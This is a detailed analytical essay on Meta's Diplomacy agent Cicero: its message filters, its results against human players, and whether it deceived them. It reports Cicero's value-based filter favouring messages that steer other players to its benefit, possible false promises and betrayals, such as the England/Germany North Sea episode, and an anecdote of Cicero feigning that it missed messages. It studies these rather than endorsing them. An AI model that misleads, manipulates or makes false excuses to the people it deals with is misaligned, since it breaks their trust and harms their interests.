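The dialogue model had the board and Cicero's recent conversations in its input, so its remarks about another player's position or messages would often be accurate, but nothing required them to be. In a message such as "I'm moving to Holland because Germany lied to me", the intent would supply the move, and the dialogue model would supply a reason of the kind people give. The planner chose moves by comparing expected scores, which the dialogue model did not receive, so Cicero could not put its actual reasons into words.

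Bakhtin and colleagues considered intents that would also have covered other players' actions or set the tone of a message. They decided against these because richer intents are harder to label in human messages, harder for the planner to choose, and more likely to give the dialogue model unfamiliar inputs. They say the intents Cicero used could not properly control several things, including questions, explanations of its actions, and the strategic release of information.

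### How closely the messages followed the plan

Giving the dialogue model a true plan guarantees an honest message only if the model follows it. Bakhtin and colleagues tested whether it does by generating messages for 126 situations with three versions of the model. One version received only the conversation, another also received the state of the game, and the full version received the intent as well. Two expert players judged whether each message was consistent with the game and with Cicero's plan, and whether it was notably good by the standards of an average human player.

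| Model's input | Consistent with the game | Consistent with the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% | 8.02 |
| Conversation and game state | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% | 7.94 |
| Conversation, game state and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% | 7.70 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, in this case real messages from human games, so a lower number is better.

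Adding the intent reduced the number of messages inconsistent with the plan from 21 to 9 out of 126. This is the most direct evidence that intents made Cicero's messages match its plans more often. The control was imperfect, since about 7% of messages were still inconsistent before any filtering. The rate may have been lower in ordinary play, because the experts had picked these situations for being interesting.

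The test is imperfect evidence of honesty. Both experts were members of the Cicero team, although they did not know which version had written which message. A message can also be consistent with a plan without mentioning it. If Cicero plans to attack France and sends France a comment about Turkey, the message might pass all three measures.

### Screening out nonsense

Cicero sent close to 130 messages in an average game, and Brown and colleagues worried that a single absurd one could drive away an ally. The dialogue model often contradicted itself, described moves that had never happened or proposed impossible ones. In one test game against a member of the team, Cicero asked Italy to move to Venice and then objected to the move.

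To catch such mistakes, they trained 16 classifiers to tell real human messages from flawed ones, and made the flawed ones in several ways:

- They swapped the names of places or powers, so that "Move to Paris" might become "Move to Picardy".
- They removed one to three earlier messages from the conversation, so that a sensible reply no longer followed from anything.
- They hid half of a message's words and had a model fill in the gaps without seeing the game. Versions of this method targeted numbers and negations such as "can't".
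- They had a weak model write whole messages, or complete sentences that began with a phrase such as "I moved to the English Channel because".

A message failed if any classifier gave it a probability of being nonsense above that classifier's threshold. The researchers tuned the thresholds on 1,448 messages, 348 of which experts had marked as nonsense. With the chosen thresholds, the classifiers caught 90% of the nonsense but rejected 63% of all messages, so about two thirds of the rejected messages were sensible. On a separate set of 362 messages, the classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense.

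Cicero could reject so many good messages because its dialogue model could write more. On the tuning data, the model needed an average of 2.7 attempts to produce a message that passed. In live games, the classifiers rejected 53% of messages. The main risk was that only bland messages would pass, because a short reply like "ok" rarely contains an error. But among messages of at least 30 characters in the test data, filtering reduced the median length by only 1.7%.

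These classifiers did little to keep Cicero honest. All 16 learned to accept what people write, so a typical human lie would probably pass. The one that checked reasons rejected 19% of messages in live games. It had learned to detect reasons made up by a weak model, which helped it catch explanations that made no sense on the board. It could not detect whether a plausible explanation was related to why Cicero had moved.

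Simpler rules handled other problems. Cicero could not repeat a message word for word within a turn. It could not open a conversation with a message under 20 characters or send two such messages in a row, because short messages tended to lead to more short messages. To block hostile language, the team used a list of offensive words and phrases, to which it added insults from the game records. Among 1,330 unfiltered messages from live games, the short-message rule caught 10%, the repetition rule 3.8%, and the offensive-language list 0.3%.

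Another list contained about 100 words and phrases about personal life, other games and technical problems, such as "timezone", "previous game" and "internet". The dialogue model had learned to mention these things because people often do while playing, but Cicero had no information about them and could only make something up. The list caught 10 of the 1,330 messages, or 0.8%. An invented personal detail that used none of the listed words could still get through, as happened in one of the messages that critics later cited.

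### Checking messages against the plan

Brown and colleagues built one filter to find messages that contradict Cicero's plan. It uses a model that predicts a player's orders from the conversation. The filter computes the probability of Cicero's planned orders given the conversation so far, then recomputes it as if Cicero had sent the candidate message. If the message lowers that probability enough, the filter discards it.

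Suppose Cicero plans to attack Belgium, and the model gives those orders a 20% probability. If Cicero drafts a message promising France that Belgium is safe, the probability might fall to 5%, and the filter would discard the message. A comment about Turkey would probably pass because it would barely change the probability.

The researchers calibrated the filter on 1,013 messages that an early version of Cicero had sent in five games against people. Experts had found 20 messages that did not match the plan. At the chosen threshold, the filter caught 13 of these (65%) and missed seven. It also discarded 24% of the other 993 messages, so only about one in twenty of the discarded messages contradicted the plan. If the final version had performed the same way, about 1% of the messages it sent, or roughly one per game, would have contradicted its current plan. This estimate is very rough because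 it rests on only 20 examples from an earlier version of the program.

In live games, the filter removed 18.78% of the messages the dialogue model generated. An expert reviewed the filter's decisions in five games between copies of Cicero and concluded that most of the discarded messages were not clear contradictions, describing some as "generic waffle". The expert still thought the filter improved the dialogue. MetaAI_Official said that the filter removes "the most egregious cases".

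The threshold may also have caused the filter to miss some messages. The filter acted when the probability of the planned orders fell by more than 0.005. If this means the simple difference between the two probabilities, as the description suggests, the filter could never act when the probability was already below 0.005. For a player with many units, any exact combination of orders may be that unlikely, particularly if it includes a surprise attack.

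### How Cicero could withhold a plan

Always basing messages on the real plan can reveal that plan to opponents. If Cicero plans to attack France and the dialogue model follows the intent faithfully, Cicero may tell France about the attack. Brown and colleagues call this an information leak and compare it to announcing that you will play rock in rock-paper-scissors. They added a value-based filter to prevent such leaks.

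The filter starts with eight candidate messages and estimates what each one would be worth to Cicero:

1. It adds the message to the conversation and recomputes the recipient's anchor policy.
2. It runs the planner again to get a new forecast of the recipient's orders.
3. It calculates Cicero's expected score if Cicero plays its planned orders against that forecast.

The new forecast is based on the message but not on Cicero's real plan, which the recipient does not know. Brown and colleagues summarise the underlying assumption as "messages affect outcomes only through beliefs". The forecast also reflects the recipient's own interests, so the filter is less likely to score wild promises or requests too highly.

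Suppose Cicero, playing England, plans to attack Belgium. The attack is worth 0.18 if France leaves Belgium unguarded and 0.14 if France defends it. Four of the eight candidates might look like this:

| Message to France | Chance that France defends | Cicero's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Announces the attack on Belgium | 90% | 0.144 |
| Asks about France's plans | 60% | 0.156 |
| Warns of a German army near Burgundy | 30% | 0.168 |
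| Promises to leave Belgium alone | 20% | 0.172 |

The filter acts only if the best and worst candidate messages differ in expected score by at least 0.007, about a twentieth of an average player's score, or by a factor of at least 1.1. The second condition matters only when the lowest score is under 0.07, so it mainly affects players who are doing badly. Brown and colleagues set these limits so that the filter would act about 15% of the time. When it does, it drops the three lowest-scoring messages, and Cicero picks one of the other five at random.

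In the example, the scores differ by 0.028, so the filter acts, and the announcement of the attack is very likely to be among the three messages it drops. If Cicero then sends the warning about the German army, and there is a German army near Burgundy, it has said nothing false, but the warning may still lead France to move its units away from Belgium. Cicero would then have withheld its plan and turned France's attention elsewhere, using a filter that scores messages by how they change the other player's expected behaviour.

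The example also shows that the value-based filter does nothing to discourage lying. It scores the false promise highest of the four because that promise is the most likely to leave Belgium undefended. However, the dialogue model is unlikely to write such a promise when the intent contains an attack, and the check against the plan should discard it if the model does. Together, the three mechanisms favour messages that neither contradict the plan nor reveal it. But if a false promise gets past the check, the value-based filter will tend to keep it and drop the honest alternatives.

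Brown and colleagues say openly that this filter chooses messages that "influence the partner's policy to be beneficial to the agent". In discussing ethics, they mention the danger that conversational AI could learn to manipulate people, and say that any manipulation through Cicero's intents is limited to plans in a board game.

*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes a writer known as Gwern, who suspected that deception could enter Cicero by another route. If certain statements tend to lead to betrayals that benefit Cicero, training might raise the estimated value of those statements, even if every component is honest on its own. Cicero's training makes this unlikely for the wording of messages, because the games it played against itself contained no dialogue and the dialogue model learned only by imitating people, not from winning or losing. Cicero's expected score affects a message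 mainly during play, when the program chooses a plan, selects the recipient's part of the intent and applies the value-based filter.

It is unclear how much the filter helped Cicero. In a blind test covering 127 situations, experts compared a message the filter had kept with one it had dropped. When they had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time, which is better than chance, and the dropped one the other 38%. Goff told Vice that giving away an attack did no harm, and that Cicero performed better even when it simply said it was attacking. If so, the leaks the filter was meant to prevent were not hurting Cicero much, though Goff gave no figures.

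### Whom Cicero wrote to

A player can also hide a plan by not writing. A separate model used the board and the conversation to predict whether a person in Cicero's position would message each of the other six players. Because this model was trained on ordinary players, it led Cicero to send too few messages. The top 5% of players on the website sent almost two and a half times as many per turn as the average player.

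Brown and colleagues therefore added two rules. During the first two years of the game, Cicero tried to write to every player on every turn. Throughout the game, it also tried to write to any player it initially planned to cooperate with that turn, meaning that one would support or convoy the other, or that both would attack the same opponent. After the first two years, the second rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of turns.

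From the game's third year on, a plan to cooperate with a player could itself prompt Cicero to start a conversation with them. Meta's researchers added no equivalent rule for players Cicero planned to attack, so Cicero would message those players only if the model predicted a message.

A victim who wrote first would usually get a reply, because Cicero ignored a message only if the model's probability of silence was 75% or more. Goff told Vice that Cicero did not volunteer information but usually answered specific questions about its plans honestly.

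## How Cicero did against people, and how much talking helped

Meta's main test of Cicero was an online league on webDiplomacy.net, where it played 40 games between 19 August and 13 October 2022. It faced 82 different people over 72 hours of play and sent 5,277 messages. Each turn allowed five minutes for negotiation, so a game could finish within two hours. Players could not see each other's usernames, and Meta did not tell them until afterwards that one of the seven players in each game was a program.

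### The score and what "human-level" means

Cicero averaged 25.8% of the score, which Bakhtin and colleagues describe as more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%. The opponents' average follows from Cicero's score, because the other six players split the remaining 74.2%. Cicero scored 1.8 times an equal share, which would be 14.3%.

Forty games is a small sample when a player can score anywhere from 0% to 100% in each one. In Meta's simulations, Cicero's average over 280 games had a margin of error of 1.7 points. If its league results varied as much from game to game, the margin over 40 games would be about 4.5 points. Cicero's average was 11.5 points above an equal share, so its lead is unlikely to be luck, but its true average against these players could easily be 22% or 30%.

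Cicero had the tenth-highest average score of the 83 competitors. Six of the nine people above it had played only one game, so a single good result gave them a high average. Excluding the 37 people who played once, Cicero came fourth of 46, which is the basis for Meta's statement that it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Among the 19 who played at least five, it came second. The person ahead of it averaged 35.0% over 11 games, and the person just behind averaged 24.5% over six. Those two people played too few games to show whether either was stronger or weaker than Cicero.

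Cicero also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, held within the league. Participants could play up to six games and were ranked by their best three. This favours people who play often, and only six of the 21 played at least five games.

"Human-level" therefore means that Cicero was clearly better than the typical player in a fast online league and about as good as its strongest regulars. Its opponents were whoever chose to play, not a panel of champions, and nearly half of them appear only once in the results.

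### How the short turns may have helped

No player wrote anything during the games to suggest they thought Cicero was an AI, though one voiced a suspicion about one of its accounts in the chat after a game. Yet Cicero sometimes contradicted its own plans or misdescribed the board. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that players missed these mistakes because everyone was in a hurry and people occasionally make similar ones. They expect formats with longer negotiation, where players work out more detailed plans, to be harder for Cicero.

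The five-minute time limit probably gave Cicero a second advantage. In that time, a person has to study the board, choose orders and type to as many as six other players. Cicero had a separate machine for each conversation, so it could answer one player without neglecting another.

Cicero still finished ahead of people in most of the independent games described below, where turns were twice as long, at ten minutes. That is fast for Diplomacy, though, and neither study tested a game in which players have a day to think about each turn.

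### Meta's own evidence on talking

The league score does not separate what Cicero gained by its moves from what it gained by its words. Meta's silent agents had done just as well in the no-press tournament, where players could not send messages. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 26% and 27% against people there. This shows that good planning alone can produce a score of this size when nobody talks, but not that Cicero could have kept quiet in a game where everybody else was talking.

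To look for an effect of conversation, Bakhtin and colleagues counted how often players supported each other's units in the league games. They compared Cicero's final orders with those it would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had sent a message. They also worked out what Diplodocus, which ignores messages, would have ordered in the same positions. They called a support "effective" if it changed the outcome, and a supported move "coordinated" if the unit receiving the support made the move.

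| Orders (averages per game) | Effective supports | Coordinated moves |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, ignoring all messages | 0.98 | 1.58 |
| Cicero, before the turn's messages | 1.10 | 2.08 |
| Cicero, after the turn's messages | 1.48 | 2.60 |
| Human players in the same games | 1.72 | 3.51 |

Conversation during the turn raised Cicero's coordinated moves by a quarter, or about one extra every two games, and its effective supports by a third. The people in these games still made a third more coordinated moves than Cicero did after talking.

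Comparing Cicero's early and late orders can both understate and overstate how much talking helped. Its plan at the start of a turn already reflected conversations from earlier turns, so the difference leaves out part of what talking contributed. But the other players' real orders responded to what Cicero wrote during the turn, so an early plan that never led to those messages was bound to fit those orders less well.

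Meta also ran simulations in which one agent played against six copies of another. The six opponents were either imitation agents, which copied human moves and messages, or copies of Cicero.

| The single agent | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six copies of Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Cicero, without intents or message filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
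| Cicero, sending no messages | 13.7% | not tested |
| Cicero, sending none and ignoring those it received | 10.8% | 10.5% |

Against the imitation agents, Cicero's score depended almost entirely on how many messages it sent, rather than on their content. Removing the intents and filters, which had made its messages more sensible, did not lower its score, because more messages got through. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that people who send each other many friendly messages usually also act friendly. The imitation agents had learned this pattern, so anyone could exploit them by sending a lot of messages.

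Copies of Cicero were much harder to influence. Writing four times as much gained the single agent 1.4 points, which is close to the margin of error. An agent that neither wrote nor read messages lost nearly four points, about a quarter of its score. An agent that kept its language but had a value function trained only on human games lost six points against the same opponents. Part of the loss from removing language came from losing information, since Cicero uses other players' messages to predict their orders, and this can help a program even if it negotiates badly.

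People are presumably less gullible than the imitation agents and more responsive than Cicero. The benefit of talking in the league, where Cicero used the more talkative setting, could therefore fall anywhere in a wide range.

### Copies of Cicero with and without sensible messages

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the value of Cicero's language independently in 180 games among copies of the program. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four played in silence. The games lasted 14 movement turns and came in three kinds, with 60 games of each:

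- The three copies wrote ordinary English, as Cicero normally does.
- Only messages about game actions got through.
- Each message was a random one from an old game, matched to the sender's power, the recipient's power and the year.

The researchers then fitted a linear regression that predicted a player's final number of supply centres from its power and the kind of message it could send. Messages limited to game actions did best, with an estimated gain of 0.2 centres over random messages. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.5 to 0.9, so the data are compatible with no benefit. Playing France instead of Russia, the middling power, had an estimated gain of 2.8 centres, with an interval from 2.0 to 3.6. That is 14 times the estimated gain from the best kind of message.

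The baseline in this comparison was random messages, so the 0.2 centres measure the benefit of sending meaningful messages over random ones, not over staying silent. The upper end of the interval, 0.9 centres, would be a useful gain in Diplomacy, nearly a fifth of an average player's 4.9. Each talking copy also had only two others that could answer, and both used a planner that gives dialogue little weight. Meta had already found in simulations that writing more to copies of Cicero achieves little.

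In these experiments, a copy of Cicero gained little from making sense to other copies. People may respond differently, so an article from the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, where several of the researchers work, went too far in concluding from the experiments that negotiation plays little part in Cicero's success.

### Two dozen games with people

For the second part of the study, Wongkamjan and colleagues recruited Diplomacy players from online forums and paid them at least $70 a game. Each of the 24 games had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the remaining seats. In total, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99, with more than 200 hours of human play. The researchers told everyone beforehand that a computer was taking part.

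The players entered their planned moves before each turn's negotiation. They marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie. They also guessed which opponents were AIs.

Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. They held 99 of the 168 seats, though, so they would have won about 14 games even if they had played no better than the people, and the win count overstates how much better Cicero played. It is fairer to compare the average number of centres that Cicero and people held at the end when playing the same power.

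| Power | People | Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 |

Cicero did better on average than people with all seven powers. Some of these averages rest on few games, since people played France 14 times but England only five. Still, the games allowed twice the league's negotiation time and Cicero's opponents knew about the program, so its lead with every power is good evidence that its strength in the league was real.

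### How the study measured broken promises and persuasion

The study counts a commitment as broken whenever the promised move is missing from the player's final orders, even after an honest change of mind. To measure persuasion, the researchers also used the players' initial plans. Suppose player *i* suggests an action *a* to player *j*. The suggestion succeeds if

*a* ∈ final orders of *j*, and *a* ∉ initial plan of *j*

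If Germany plans to move to the North Sea, England suggests Sweden, and Germany goes to Sweden, then England has persuaded Germany. For people, the initial plan is what they entered before the talking began. For Cicero, the researchers took it from its logged intents.

The results depended on who was writing to whom:

| | Cicero to people | People to Cicero | People to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
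| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 8.6% | 21.1% |
| Messages the sender marked as a lie | not applicable | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Messages the recipient marked as a lie | 14.4% | not applicable | 7.1% |

The figures for lies that senders marked are shares of the messages sent to Cicero and to people, respectively. Wongkamjan and colleagues instead divide both counts, 273 lies to Cicero and 45 to people, by all 7,395 messages that people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%. On either calculation, people lied to Cicero much more often than to each other.

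### Broken commitments

By the study's count, Cicero broke its word about half as often per message as people did when they wrote to each other. But Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat in each game, compared with 107 for a person, and many of them promised nothing, which lowers its rate. Counted per seat, and including messages to both people and copies of Cicero, the numbers of broken commitments were almost the same, at about 1.3 a game for Cicero and 1.4 for people. An opponent who wants to know how often a partner will let them down might well care more about this count than about the rate per message.

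Jonathan May, one of the study's researchers, was harsher about Cicero's messages in the Information Sciences Institute article, calling them "not reflective of what it's actually doing". The study found that fewer than one message in a hundred contradicted Cicero's moves, so his criticism is more plausible if he meant that much of what Cicero wrote did nothing to advance its plans.

### Perceived lies

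People marked 1,005 of the 6,960 messages they received from Cicero as lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. The marks show that people distrusted Cicero, but they are very weak evidence of how often it lied, because the players were poor at spotting lies. Recipients caught five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling each other. They also marked 157 messages from people as lies when the senders had not.

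Cicero won most of these games without convincing people that it was a good partner, and that distrust still matters for negotiation. In a survey after the games, players agreed in 45% of the 42 responses that the human players had communicated transparently, but in only 17% that the AIs had. About half disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, compared with 31% for other players. Only 14% said they enjoyed talking to the AIs.

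### Persuasion

Both Cicero and people tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages. People succeeded with other people 21.1% of the time, while Cicero succeeded 10.9% of the time. This is the study's strongest evidence that Cicero negotiated less well than its opponents, especially since the researchers could identify persuasion more accurately than broken commitments.

Some of the gap may come from how the experiment was set up. The players knew an AI was present and were trying to identify it, so they may have rejected suggestions because they suspected the AI had made them. Meta had kept Cicero's identity secret partly for this reason. In its earlier no-press games, several people said they had tried to find the agent to attack it.

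The definition may also understate how persuasive Cicero was. Because Cicero mostly asks for moves that the recipient is already likely to make, some of its requests will match what the recipient was planning anyway. If the study counted these requests as attempts, they could never count as successes, because the move was already in the initial plan. The measure also would not count a message that persuaded a player to keep to a plan they were having doubts about, such as staying loyal to an ally, because the plan would not have changed.

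### Recognising the AI

Wongkamjan and colleagues report that people could identify Cicero reliably but not perfectly. They used the F-score, which combines precision (the share of players labeled as AIs who were AIs) with recall (the share of AIs that players found). The score averaged 0.58 after the first movement turn and rose to 0.81 by the end of the game. Even people playing against Cicero for the first time reached 0.77.

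These numbers are less impressive than they look because Cicero held most of the seats. With two to four people in each game, about two thirds of a person's opponents were copies of the program. A player who called every opponent an AI would have had perfect recall and a precision of about 0.66, for an F-score of about 0.8. Guessing by coin toss would have given about 0.57. The players may therefore have started out guessing and then learned to tell Cicero from people, or they may have become more willing to call everyone an AI. The average F-score fits either explanation. Players agreed in only 29% of the survey responses that they had been able to identify all the AIs.

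Meta's league does not settle the matter either. Nobody there was looking for a program, so the lack of accusations shows that Cicero could avoid raising suspicion, which is easier than going undetected by players who are trying to spot one.

### What the text parser could not read

To count broken commitments, the researchers had to identify the moves each message promised. They used a parser, a program that converts English into abstract meaning representation (AMR), a notation for who does what to whom. They trained it on Diplomacy messages annotated by hand. This training raised the parser's score from 22.8 to 66.6 on a standard 0-to-100 scale of how closely its output matched the human annotations.

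The researchers then had experts check 4,792 messages. The experts considered 28 of them deceptive, and the detector had flagged 20 of those, for a recall of 0.71. It had also flagged 19 harmless messages, so its precision was only 0.51. For persuasion, its precision was 0.81 and its recall was 0.72.

About half of the broken commitments in the study's figures are therefore probably false alarms. The comparison between Cicero and people still holds if the errors affect both equally. But Cicero and people write differently, and the check was too small to show whether the parser is equally accurate for both. If two thirds of the flags on Cicero's messages to people were correct, but only one third of those on messages between people, the rate of broken commitments would be about 0.5% for both.

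The parser's mistakes show how easily this could happen. In one game, Turkey asked Italy to retreat to Budapest, and Italy said it would if its unit was forced out of Serbia. The parser missed the condition and read the reply as a promise to move to Serbia. It sometimes invented a move when a player answered only "Sure". It also looked back only one message, so it missed agreements reached over longer conversations. In one such exchange, Germany and France agreed to keep their armies out of the regions along their border, and Germany then moved into one of them.

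Above all, the detector checks only promises about particular moves, so it cannot catch a player who proposes an alliance with no intention of honouring it. In their later paper *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted 842 lies from twelve earlier human games by keyword, and only 286, about a third, concerned moves. The classifier in that paper also depends on parsed proposals. It caught 24% of the lies in its test, and 41 of the 61 it missed contained no proposal that the parser could extract.

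The players' own labels show the same gap. In a sample of 1,611 human messages from four games, the senders marked 75 as lies and the experts judged 16 deceptive. Only three messages were in both groups. In one of the 13 that only the experts judged deceptive, France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true, and then moved there. France may have been sincere at the time. A low rate of broken commitments is therefore weak evidence about how often Cicero or its opponents misled someone.

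The measures also leave out Cicero's silences and the excuses it gave for them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, includes one from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player on the Cicero team. Zijlstra recalls that Cicero often stopped writing to players once it had settled on a move they would dislike. On the next turn it would apologise and say that it had not seen their message in time. Zijlstra says the other player often accepted this and kept cooperating, unless Cicero had used the excuse on them before.

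If he is right, talking helped Cicero keep allies after it had let them down, a benefit that neither study measured. But this is one team member's recollection, and he gives no counts. His explanation is that the value-based filter rejected every candidate message, but in Meta's published description that filter drops three candidates out of eight. One of the other filters may have been responsible.

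### Later evidence

The closest thing to a replication is *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group. It reports 12 more games between people and Cicero, again with ten-minute turns. Cicero won eight. It probably filled about half the seats, so this is only slightly more than the six wins expected if all players were equally skilled, but its opponents were getting help from Cicero itself.

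To test whether Cicero's advice helped, the researchers randomly gave each player its suggested moves, its suggested messages, both or neither on each turn. Players with move advice tended to gain slightly more centres than those without any, and players with both kinds gained the most. Players with only message advice tended to do worse. This fits the view that Cicero's moves were more useful than its messages, though the messages seem to have helped players who could also see the plan behind them.

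The experiment is a weak test of the suggested messages because players rarely accepted them. Newcomers to Diplomacy accepted 33% of the move advice and 6% of the message advice. Experienced players accepted 6% of the move advice and 3% of the message advice. But many players sent something close to the suggested text in their own words. In the survey, players described the suggested messages as useful for quick, simple communication but inadequate for anything specific to their alliances.

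Among people, talking is correlated with winning. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label messages in human games from webDiplomacy.net for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. All eight were associated with gaining centres in the same year. The strongest correlation, for discussing moves, was 0.24, which would account for about 6% of the variation in gains. Eventual winners also used more of these tactics than losers with the same number of centres.

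This does not show that the messages caused the gains, since a player whose alliance is going well has more to discuss and more reason to be friendly. Still, the finding is a reason not to generalise from Cicero to Diplomacy as a whole. If talking contributed little to Cicero's results, that may be because Cicero negotiated poorly and could win anyway, not because negotiation has little value in the game.

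### Strong play, uncertain negotiation

Two groups of researchers tested Cicero against people, using different opponents and time limits, and both found that it outscored most of them. Only one group told the players about the program. There is no similar evidence that Cicero negotiated better than most people. Talking helped it coordinate its moves with other players somewhat, but people coordinated more and were about twice as successful at persuading each other. In Meta's simulations, Cicero did worse when it was silent, but making its messages more sensible helped little or not at all. It may have needed to talk mainly so that others would treat it as a possible ally, and then relied on its planner to make good use of their cooperation.

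Testing this would require games in which people talk normally and Cicero's language varies. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed a small version, with five to ten games against people in which Cicero could write only about moves, to see whether it would still win as often. Their two follow-up papers studied advice and lie detection instead.

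## The disputed messages and what produced them

Meta's claims about Cicero's honesty became stronger the further they got from the technical paper. Bakhtin and colleagues called Cicero's dialogue "largely honest and helpful" and acknowledged that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. In a statement quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's creators, wrote that it was "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take", although those plans sometimes changed. A Meta AI page promoted the program's strength "through its use of honesty", and Vice wrote that Cicero's creators had deliberately removed its ability to lie.

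Park and colleagues began their project as a critique of these claims. They read the game records that Meta had released, posted a preprint in 2023 and published the final version in the journal *Patterns* in May 2024. Both versions accuse Cicero of planning deceptions in advance, breaking its agreements and telling plain untruths, though the wording softened slightly from "bald-faced lies" to "outright falsehoods". In both, Park and colleagues quote Lewis's "never intentionally backstab" without his remark about Cicero changing its mind, though they do argue against that explanation in the case they consider clearest.

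Their main text describes four episodes. Given how Cicero worked, there are five ways the messages could have come about:

- Cicero planned to keep a promise when it made it, then replanned.
- The promise concerned a later turn, for which a model that imitates people supplied the moves.
- The dialogue model contradicted Cicero's planned orders, and the filter that checks messages against the plan missed it.
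- The value-based filter discarded franker messages and left a misleading one.
- The dialogue model imitated something people say about a subject the intent doesn't cover.

For a promise about the current turn, premeditated deception would normally require the third of these, a contradiction that the filter missed.

### The promise to England

In game 438141, Cicero played France against human opponents. It proposed to Germany that one of them invade the North Sea, which England held, and Germany agreed to do it. Cicero then offered England an alliance and promised support, and England accepted. Cicero then wrote back to Germany. In a summary of their work, Park and colleagues quote the message as "Move to the North Sea, England thinks I'm supporting him."

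The critics' accounts differ on what Cicero had promised. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Park, Goldstein and colleagues wrote that Cicero had promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. The preprint and The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans* describe the same promise. In the *Patterns* version, however, Park and colleagues wrote that Cicero had promised to support England's move from the North Sea to Belgium. They added that Cicero attacked England in Belgium at the end of the turn, which the earlier accounts don't mention.

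This difference affects whether the promise could have been sincere. A promise to defend the North Sea conflicts with the plan Cicero had just made with Germany, because French support for the English fleet there would help keep the Germans out. But France could support the English fleet into Belgium while Germany sailed into the empty sea behind it, so a single set of French orders would have matched what Cicero told both players. England would still have been walking into a trap, because Cicero left out its plan with Germany, but the promise of support would have been true.

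If the *Patterns* version is right, Cicero may therefore have broken its word only when it attacked Belgium, and a late change of plan could explain that. The attack also fits poorly with the German invasion. If the French attack stopped an English fleet from moving to Belgium, that fleet stayed in the North Sea, where it could block a German fleet that had no support. Park and colleagues don't give the full orders, so the German fleet may have had support, but even then a planner working with Germany throughout would have had some reason to let the English fleet leave.

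Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain the episode, because Cicero allied with England only after planning with Germany to betray England. A human player who agreed to an attack and then offered the victim help would very probably be lying. But Cicero made a new plan whenever it sent or received a message, and it gave earlier agreements little weight. Its agreement with Germany is therefore weak evidence of what it planned when it wrote to England.

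Cicero may have had more than one plan at a time. In the league, a separate machine handled each of its six conversations, and Bakhtin and colleagues say that these machines "operated wholly independently". Because the planner partly used random sampling, two machines could produce different plans from the same position. The machine writing to England could have planned to support England while the machine writing to Germany planned an attack. Each message would have matched the plan behind it, as Lewis said, but Cicero as a whole would have been making incompatible promises. Nobody has shown that this happened in game 438141, but the critics' argument from the order of the messages doesn't rule it out.

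Alternatively, Cicero may have planned to attack England all along, and the dialogue model may have made a false promise anyway. The model had the fewest honest examples to learn from for hostile plans, and the filter missed about a third of the contradictions in Meta's test. The value-based filter would then have tended to keep the promise, since England would be easier to attack if it expected French help. In that case, Park and colleagues would be right that Cicero promised support it already planned to withhold.

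The last message to Germany looks like the strongest evidence for this. From a human player, "England thinks I'm supporting him" would be close to a confession. Cicero's intent for a message to Germany contained planned orders for France and Germany, so it could have supplied the request to enter the North Sea, but it did not include England's beliefs. The statement about England came from the dialogue model, which could read Cicero's conversation with England, and people who plot together often tell each other whether the victim has been fooled. The message therefore shows that the dialogue model could describe England's belief, but not whether Cicero had planned to make that belief false.

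The timing of the messages would help decide between these explanations. Park and colleagues give the order of the messages but not the season or year of the game in which Cicero sent them. The phrase "at the end of the turn" suggests that the promise and the attack on Belgium belong to the same turn. If so, Cicero was not merely repeating the kind of promise people make about later turns. The phrase doesn't show when Cicero made its agreement with Germany. If Cicero made it minutes before the promise, the promise looks more like deliberate deception. If Cicero made it a turn earlier, the board had changed in between and Cicero had chosen its orders afresh.

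Dates alone would not prove premeditation, because Cicero could change its plan several times within a turn. Proving it would require knowing the intent behind the message to England. Wongkamjan and colleagues used logged intents to study Cicero's plans in their own games, but Park and colleagues report none for the disputed messages.

### The demilitarised zone

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, regions that both players would keep their units out of. Park and colleagues say it then "quickly" proposed to Germany that they attack England instead. They classify this as betrayal, which they treat separately from premeditated deception, so their case doesn't depend on Cicero being insincere when it agreed.

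Cicero could easily make such a promise in good faith and then fail to keep it. The agreement usually lasts for several turns. If Cicero's current orders happen to keep its units out of the zone, agreeing is consistent with the plan, so the filter has no grounds to block the message. But the planner has not chosen orders for later turns. The intent for those turns only copies human habits, and people often agree to demilitarised zones.

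Two explanations therefore fit the episode well, depending on what "quickly" means. If Cicero wrote to Germany during the same turn, it had probably changed its plan, or two of its machines had planned differently. If it wrote on a later turn, it may have promised England something that its planner had never evaluated. The filter may also have missed a contradiction, but only if Cicero was already planning to enter the zone when it agreed to stay out, and Park and colleagues offer no evidence of that. They also describe a proposal to attack England but don't say whether Cicero broke the agreement on the board.

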